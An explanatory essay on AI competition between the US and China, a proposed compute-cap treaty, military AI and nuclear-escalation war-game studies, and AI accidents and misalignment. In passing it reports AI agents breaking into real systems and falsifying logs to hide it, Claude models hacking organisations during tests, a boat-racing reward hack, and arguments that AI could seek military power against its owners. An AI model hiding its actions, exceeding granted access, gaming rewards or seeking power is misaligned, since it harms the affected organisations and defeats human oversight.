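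Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The AI Plus plan supports this conclusion, because its targets are about how widely people use AI rather than how intelligent it becomes. Xi also told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence, because a government that was secretly racing would probably say the same.

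China's decisions about chips are better evidence, because they require a sacrifice. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the best American AI chip they could get with a licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. A country desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every chip it could. China seems to accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States, though that would also make sense if it expected a long race.

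Some Chinese companies aim for superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. A company's ambition is not a government programme, but that applies equally to the United States, where the ambition also comes mostly from companies. Chinese companies have also let anyone download some of their best models, as DeepSeek did with R1. This would be strange for a country that wanted sole control of a decisive technology, though a company that is behind can release its models to gain customers and stop releasing them once it is ahead.

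Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a race to superintelligence comes mainly from American actors. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he says there is little evidence of a matching Chinese effort and that the story is dangerous because people may act on it. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with three colleagues, examines technology companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the rivalry.

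American companies have something to gain from the claim that the United States and China are racing. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (*Beijing Review*, 2026) notes that OpenAI has invoked competition with China when arguing about infrastructure and policy, and has described AI as a race that the United States "can and must win". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. The claim could still be true, even though it is useful to these companies. *Beijing Review* is also a Chinese state magazine, and China has its own interest in presenting the United States as the country that is racing.

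People who see China as a close and determined competitor point mainly to how little it trails the United States. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

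These are good reasons to think that China wants to stay near the frontier and is able to, but they are not evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. A country that only wanted good products and weapons would also copy the leader. Still, the replies reveal a gap in Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. If China is only months behind, its government could decide to race and soon be a serious contender. American officials can infer little about what China would do in two years from the fact that it isn't racing today, especially if the United States started a Manhattan Project in the meantime.

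### How a false belief can start a real race

The RAND game in which each country loses 30 by racing shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can come true. In that game, a country does better to hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose that the United States and China are each 80% sure of the other, so both hold back. American officials then read a mistaken report about a secret Chinese project, their confidence falls to 50%, and they speed up. China had no such project, but it can see new American data centres and hear American speeches about winning. Its confidence falls to almost zero and it speeds up as well, so a year later the report looks accurate.

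Export controls can work in a similar way. Edemilson Paraná, writing in *Beijing Review*, describes a cycle in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps each side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe, even if neither government wants a race.

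The United States could also make the opposite mistake. If China were racing and the United States failed to notice, it could fall behind without ever having decided whether to compete. The sensible response is to look for signs that would distinguish a race to superintelligence from ordinary competition. For example, China might gather its chips and best researchers in one secret project, or its companies might suddenly stop publishing research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. An increase in the number of Chinese chatbots would be almost no evidence of such a project.

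### What the two governments have agreed

In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard reports that little further cooperation followed until 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. At their next meeting, in Washington in September, the two leaders agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

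The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one trigger might be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

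A channel like this could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the United States had attacked them, and a quick explanation could greatly affect their decision. But the American government could explain the incident only if it knew about it, and Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Even the company may not know at first. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. China would also have to believe the explanation, even though a state that had launched an attack deliberately could give the same one.

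Neither government presented the September agreement as a limit on AI development. Kratsios said the United States would not let dialogue "drift toward global governance". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the talks emphasised preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Rivals can agree to keep AI out of the hands of criminals without slowing the race between them.

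*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (Reuters, 2026) summarises a speech on 10 November in which Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. Shared testing methods could reduce accidents in both countries. They could also help each side judge how capable the other's models are, though that knowledge could make either side hurry more, as in the race models.

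After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The word "major" also leaves armies a lot of discretion, since one could decide that a single drone strike was minor.

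Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details, and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China, but he had still told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The official Chinese account mentions an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries and Xi's remarks about AI safety. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

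Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to stay ahead. Keeping the two separate probably makes agreement easier, because neither country has to give up anything it hopes to win, but it also means that the talks do not reduce the pressure to hurry. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

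### What a binding limit would need

A real limit would have to go much further, as in the proposal by Scher and colleagues to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. Their main concern is misalignment, but they argue that a halt would also reduce misuse and the danger of war. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pact between the two, without enforcement elsewhere, would last only a couple of years before the next country caught up.

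The agreement would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. This computation is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

People could go on using existing AI systems, but the agreement would ban new training runs on the scale of those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

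Inspectors would check that countries obey by counting chips. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so the coalition could track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the facility, but might later rely on tamper-resistant devices built into the chips.

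The 16-chip limit would prevent a single cluster from quickly reaching the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would take about two years. But they would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a run requires approval, in about a week, so someone with a small legal cluster could carry out such a run without any inspector noticing. A hundred of these clusters, costing about $50 million, could in theory reach the upper limit in a week if they worked together. Slow connections between them would make this take much longer, but a state could easily afford more clusters.

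Chips that a country hid before the agreement began would be a bigger problem than small clusters, because inspectors could not trace them from the factory. American export controls may worsen this problem by encouraging China to make its own chips. Foreign sales records show roughly how many American chips China has bought, but outsiders know less about how many chips it makes. A government hoping for a future agreement would have to consider this drawback, though it is not a decisive reason to sell China better chips, which would also make China a stronger competitor.

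Inspectors would need to know what each chip is doing as well as where it is. The coalition would start by distinguishing chips that train new systems from chips that run existing ones. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and learn from the results. Most of the computing for this goes to running the model, so a cheating developer could make some of its training look like ordinary use. Closer inspection might catch this, but it would also put inspectors in a good position to steal the developer's secrets.

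The cap would also weaken as methods improved. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after two years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. They would enforce this with legal bans, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

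Checking seems most likely to fail for these research limits. A new training method can fit in a notebook, and a few people can keep it secret. Interviews and whistleblowing depend on researchers being free to speak, so they are less reliable in an authoritarian state or inside any country's secret programme. The agreement might still work without catching every violation. A government would find it hard to exploit a new method without a large supply of unmonitored chips, and hiding those chips would require many people to keep quiet.

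If a country kept building superintelligence anyway, the coalition could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project. Disruption would carry much the same danger of war as the threats of sabotage in MAIM. An agreement could reduce that danger by settling in advance what counts as a violation, but a nuclear power might not accept a finding that it had committed one.

Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it. The United States would give up its lead, both countries would let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities, and everyone would lose benefits that more capable AI could have brought. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on doesn't even require either country to count its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the full agreement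 in stages, and the two governments could start counting chips before they agreed on a cap. Waiting could make a later agreement harder to check, because chips may spread to more places and more countries may learn to make them.

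## AI built for war and the risk of escalation

Rivalry leads most directly to deliberate harm when armed forces commission AI systems meant to find, disable or kill an enemy. These systems can also make an ordinary crisis harder to stop, because they act quickly and fail in ways that armed forces are still learning about.

### What armed forces use, and who decides to fire

The best-documented military use of AI is sorting through intelligence. Project Maven, an American program that analyses drone footage, can pick out potential targets by itself. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the US Defense Department's most prominent AI tool. A person still decides whether to strike, but the software influences which targets that person considers.

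It is harder to establish how carefully people check those targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, though they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called the software a database for cross-checking intelligence.

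Drones in Ukraine have limited autonomy. An operator chooses a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. There is much less evidence of drones choosing whom to kill. People often cite a 2020 attack in Libya as the first case, based on a report by United Nations investigators. The investigators described the drones as able to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that the drones were working that way during the attack or that they killed anyone.

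Armies also want to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help with planning. By July 2023 the US Defense Department was testing five of them on a simulated conflict, according to Rivera and colleagues. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The public does not know what Claude did. It could have been anything from summarising documents to helping choose a landing site.

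States use AI for cyberattacks too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. Some passwords that the model listed as obtained did not work.

### How each side shortens its checks

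Suppose two armies each take ten minutes to check a target before firing. One cuts this to five minutes and starts destroying the other's guns before they can move. The other cuts its check to two minutes, and before long both let software fire within seconds. Neither is now faster than the other, but both have given up the checks that might have spared a hospital or a convoy of their own troops.

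An army's checks can stop working even while they formally remain in place. An officer who has to approve 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has nearly five minutes for each, but if software supplies 1,000, the officer has about 29 seconds for each. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who come to rely on an AI adviser may carry out its proposals with little thought, so that the AI in effect makes the decisions.

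Air defence operators have long had to act without time to deliberate, because a missile can arrive so quickly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and killed both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide. The deaths were an accident, since the operators meant to destroy a missile, but the time pressure came from having to defend against missile attack.

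Many military decisions gain little from the speed of automation. A strike on a bridge can wait for an hour's review, and a blockade takes weeks to have an effect. The pressure to automate is greatest when targets move or shoot back, and when each side thinks the other has already automated.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials.

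By contrast, Hegseth, the secretary of war, described military AI in a January 2026 strategy memo as a race that the faster side will win. He judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of imperfect alignment. The race models in earlier sections assume that competitors trade safety for speed, and the memo makes that trade an explicit policy.

The memo also told the department to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said that today's AI was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. The department replied that the law, not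 a supplier, should determine how it uses what it buys.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It said the agreement also protected against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were split.

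The department had a reasonable point, since few people would want a company's terms of service to decide how a democracy defends itself. But the law it appealed to has a large gap, because neither American law nor any treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal is also a weak check when a competitor can take the contract, and commercial rivalry then removes one of the limits on military rivalry.

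### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Many of them favour banning weapons that can't be used within the laws of war, such as those that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and regulating the rest. In December 2024, 166 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty there. The group had to report to a conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding agreement by that year.

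A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would be hard to enforce even if states agreed to one. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on a software setting that its owner can change after the inspectors leave. A state that kept its promise would worry that its enemy hadn't, and that fear is what drives states to automate.

In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an American–Chinese agreement on AI arms control and called for a new détente based on one. The later understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions is a small step towards such an agreement. Ferguson draws a parallel with the nuclear arms race. That precedent is uncomfortable because the superpowers had to come to the brink of war, in the Cuban missile crisis, before they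 limited their arsenals and tests.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

If officials under pressure begin to rely on language models, the models' advice will matter. Researchers have tested what models might advise by having them play leaders in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment with five models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day, and chose among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model played three scenarios ten times each, and one of the scenarios began without any conflict.

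The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and they built up their armed forces in every scenario, although disarming also brought benefits. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. The eight countries together took hundreds of actions in a simulated fortnight, so this averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models safer and more obedient chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

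All these models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They suggest the models may have escalated because scholars write more about how wars escalate than about how countries de-escalate them. The experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better under the same rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a war game. In the game, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the president twice, the second time after a new American AI weapon had misfired and killed some of the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, with each model simulating whole teams of experts.

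The models resembled the experts in many respects. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. After a conciliatory first move, expert teams acted aggressively in the second round 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the gap between the experts and GPT-4 may be due to chance.

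A more telling difference was that members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, even when Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the players had to argue. Whether they told the models that every player was a strict pacifist or that every player was an aggressive sociopath also made no significant difference. An army that rehearsed a crisis with such a model could learn how a typical adviser might respond, but very little about how a particular enemy would.

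### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

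At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level in the games it played, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Full nuclear war |
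|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for signalling, a much milder act than using nuclear weapons. In Payne's paper, both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95%. Only one game can have avoided nuclear use, the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signals.

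The rules help to explain these figures. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A player that conceded while its opponent pressed on therefore lost territory. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought an extra advantage. Given these rules, it is not very surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, though Payne finds this alarming. Payne told Axios that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). How often they do so in this game doesn't show how likely they would be to advise it in a real war.

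Comparisons within the game are more informative, because every model played under the same rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

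The game also shows how an accident can make deliberate escalation worse. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more extreme than the player had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but it reached that level twice when accidents escalated orders that were already nearly as drastic. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

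Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Claude's opponents generally considered its threats credible, but when two copies of Claude played each other, nuclear weapons were in use by the fourth turn. This result counts against the hope that two armies advised by the same dependable model would restrain each other.

Payne suggests that the models may be so ready to use tactical nuclear weapons because they lack the horror that restrains people, or because they absorbed Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. That writing reflected real policy. Ferguson recounts that the United States adopted tactical nuclear weapons as part of a "flexible response" because a threat to answer any attack with all-out war wasn't credible. Payne adds that people's restraint may be weaker than it looks, since the world has only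 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons.

### How stable the models' advice is

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. They are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also works on military AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the country making the decision, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model.

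Some of the gap between this result and Payne's 95% comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 47%. The rewards for escalation and the growing bitterness of a long conflict could plausibly explain the rest. A model that seems safe when asked once may therefore be unsafe over a crisis that lasts for weeks.

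The models were also inconsistent. When asked an identical question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of the escalation cases, and in 24% a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. An official who asked the same question twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and diplomacy the second. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

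The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when acting for North Korea and in 10% when acting for the United States. This may reflect real differences between the countries' policies. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

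None of these experiments compares language models with people on the use of nuclear weapons. Only Lamparth and colleagues' game had human players, and it was the only one of the four without nuclear options. The experiments also leave out the arrangement that armies are most likely to adopt, in which a model advises an official who can question it, ignore it or trust it too much. They are good evidence that a model's advice can change with deadlines, wording and chance, but poor evidence that AI is more warlike than the people it would advise.

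### AI and the decision to launch

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Officers have to detect the launch, decide whether the warning is real and reach the president, who may have only a few minutes left to respond. AI could shorten this time by speeding up the fighting before a launch. It could also make leaders afraid of losing their weapons or communications if they wait.

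A state might respond by automating its retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite a system the Soviet Union built, nicknamed the "dead hand", as a precedent for automating launch decisions. By most accounts, it was only partly automatic. Once the leadership had activated it in a crisis, it monitored for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker, who still had to act.

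Such a system could plausibly make war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait to see whether a warning is false. Payne also cites experimental research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. But a threat that nobody can withdraw is dangerous if the sensors are wrong.

In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an even closer call during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its crew, out of radio contact, didn't know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the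 flotilla and happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it.

People often cite Arkhipov to show that humans must stay in control, but his case can also be used to argue the opposite, since two of the three men were ready to fire and the third was there by luck. The case more clearly supports requiring the consent of several people who are free to disagree before a launch. The simulated teams in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment would be a poor substitute for such a group because their members nearly always agreed with one another.

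Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. These pledges are useful, but other states can't easily check them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them, and think automation may appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground, since it has more reason to fear that an enemy's first strike would destroy its forces or kill its leaders.

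The pledges also cover only the decision to launch. A president who personally orders a launch has kept the pledge, even if software detected the supposed attack, estimated its size and drew up the list of responses. A hostile state might try to deceive that software, and Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that clever manipulation can fool the most advanced AI systems.

### Whether AI could prevent misunderstandings

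Many crises become dangerous because leaders misread each other, and AI might help prevent this. Rendall and colleagues note that an advanced system could be less prone to the emotions and mental limitations that distort human judgement. It could also help monitor arms control agreements. If it examined satellite images and radio traffic in one minute instead of six, a president would have five more minutes to think.

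Whether the president gets those five minutes depends on what the rival does. If both countries' nuclear forces can survive a first strike, neither has to hurry, and both can spend the saved time on checking, so the software could prevent a war. If one country fears that its missiles will be destroyed on the ground, it may use the time to fire sooner, and the same software could hasten a war.

Payne's games give limited support to the idea that AI would read an opponent better than people would. The models often predicted each other's moves quite well, but they failed badly when a deadline changed an opponent's behaviour. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike. It then predicted another empty threat, and the game ended in full nuclear war. People make this mistake too, but an AI adviser that also makes it can't correct them. The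 case for AI is stronger for narrower tasks, such as recognising a missile test from its flight path, because engineers can check the answers against many past examples.

### Why an AI or its owner might seek military power

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2019), Turchin and Denkenberger argue that AI could become military even if nobody intended it to. They start from the idea, familiar from concerns about misaligned AGI, that power helps with almost any goal.

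An AI that can improve itself may have rivals, such as governments that want to stop it or other AI projects that are catching up. To protect its plans, it would need to defeat them, deter them or bargain with them. Military power, whether weapons or the ability to take over an enemy's computers, helps with all three. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that even a benevolent AI could become a dangerous military AI.

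The owner of such an AI would have similar reasons. A government that built one first might fear that a rival would soon follow, and could ask the system how to prevent that. Turchin and Denkenberger expect such efforts to merge with ordinary national defence. An AI developed in a defence programme might improve faster with state resources, but it would also have learned distorted values. They warn of nuclear strikes on rival AI projects, blackmail with the threat of a global catastrophe, and war between two AIs.

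Proponents of the argument recognise that the pressure depends on how fast AI improves and how many rivals there are. A system that quickly pulls far ahead may not have to fight anyone, while one with many near-equals may gain more by trading with them. The argument is also weaker for an AI with limited aims, such as finishing a report by Friday, because military power would do little to help it achieve them.

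There is no direct evidence for such a drive, and the closest is the arms build-up in Rivera and colleagues' simulations, which happened even without an initial conflict. But the models were playing countries, some of which had instructions to change the world order, so the build-up may only reflect what they had learned about how countries behave. The argument about owners needs fewer assumptions, because governments already seek military power and are unlikely to ignore a new source of it. The harm is deliberate if the owner seeks that power and uses it, but the cause is misalignment if the AI seeks it against its owner's wishes.

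### From a battlefield to a global catastrophe

An autonomous drone that mistakes farm workers for soldiers may kill a dozen people. Even thousands of such mistakes in one war would be terrible but would not threaten humanity. AI weapons could cause a global catastrophe only if the harm spread far beyond the people they were aimed at.

The most plausible way for military AI to cause mass deaths is through a war between nuclear powers, because the weapons that would do most of the killing already exist. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of automated warfare in which accidents escalate before humans can intervene. Suppose one state's drones wrongly identify a patrol boat as hostile and sink it. The other state's defences automatically destroy the drones' base and jam the satellites that guided them. If those satellites also carry warnings of nuclear attack, the first state's leaders may think an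 attack is about to begin. Software would have escalated the conflict to this point in minutes, and the frightened leaders would then decide how to respond.

Cyberweapons can spread by themselves. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program aimed at Ukraine that disabled hospitals, ports and factories around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The attack was deliberate, but much of the damage was accidental. An AI that could find new weaknesses as it spread would be harder to stop. But it would probably have to shut down power or food supplies in many countries for months, or interfere with nuclear forces, to kill as many people as a nuclear war.

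Autonomous weapons could also kill very large numbers of people if they became cheap enough. A massacre normally needs many people willing to take part, and some refuse or make it public. With a million small drones, a government would need only a factory to build them and a few operators, so the number of victims would no longer depend on how many people were willing to kill. This harm would be entirely deliberate, and it might remain within one country.

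Escalation between nuclear powers is the easiest of these dangers to reduce without giving up military AI. States can keep the computers that run battlefield weapons separate from those that warn of nuclear attack, and avoid using the same satellites for both. They can also require a person to approve any strike on another nuclear power's territory. This rule hinders commanders little in a war against a weaker enemy and most in the first hours of a war between great powers, when they will be most tempted to drop it.

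## Accident, misalignment and runaway optimisation

Armies build AI weapons to hurt an enemy, but an AI system meant for writing software or booking appointments can also do serious harm. Its makers may set it up carelessly, give it the wrong goal, or train it to pursue a goal they didn't intend. In the worst case, a very capable system with a wrong goal would take power from people.

### Ordinary failure in complex organisations

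Many industrial disasters have ordinary causes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complicated and so tightly connected that small faults will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator appeared to show that it had closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

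Organisations try to prevent such accidents with several layers of checks. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only one in a thousand. But if all three rest on the same false assumption, they can all miss the same fault.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, when in fact they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. Neither company had checked the connections properly or watched the tests closely enough to notice. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, and Anthropic's first search, which covered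 141,006 test runs, missed a fourth incident, which dated from January.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. Mowshowitz adds that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get round them will do so. Robinson is only one witness, but the Anthropic case supports his point about culture, since a rule that test machines must be offline is of little use if everybody assumes that somebody else has checked.

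### Goals that people specify badly

A system can also do harm when it works as its makers planned, because they asked for the wrong thing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, but rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program learned to drive its boat in circles, hitting the same few targets while the boat crashed and caught fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without completing the course.

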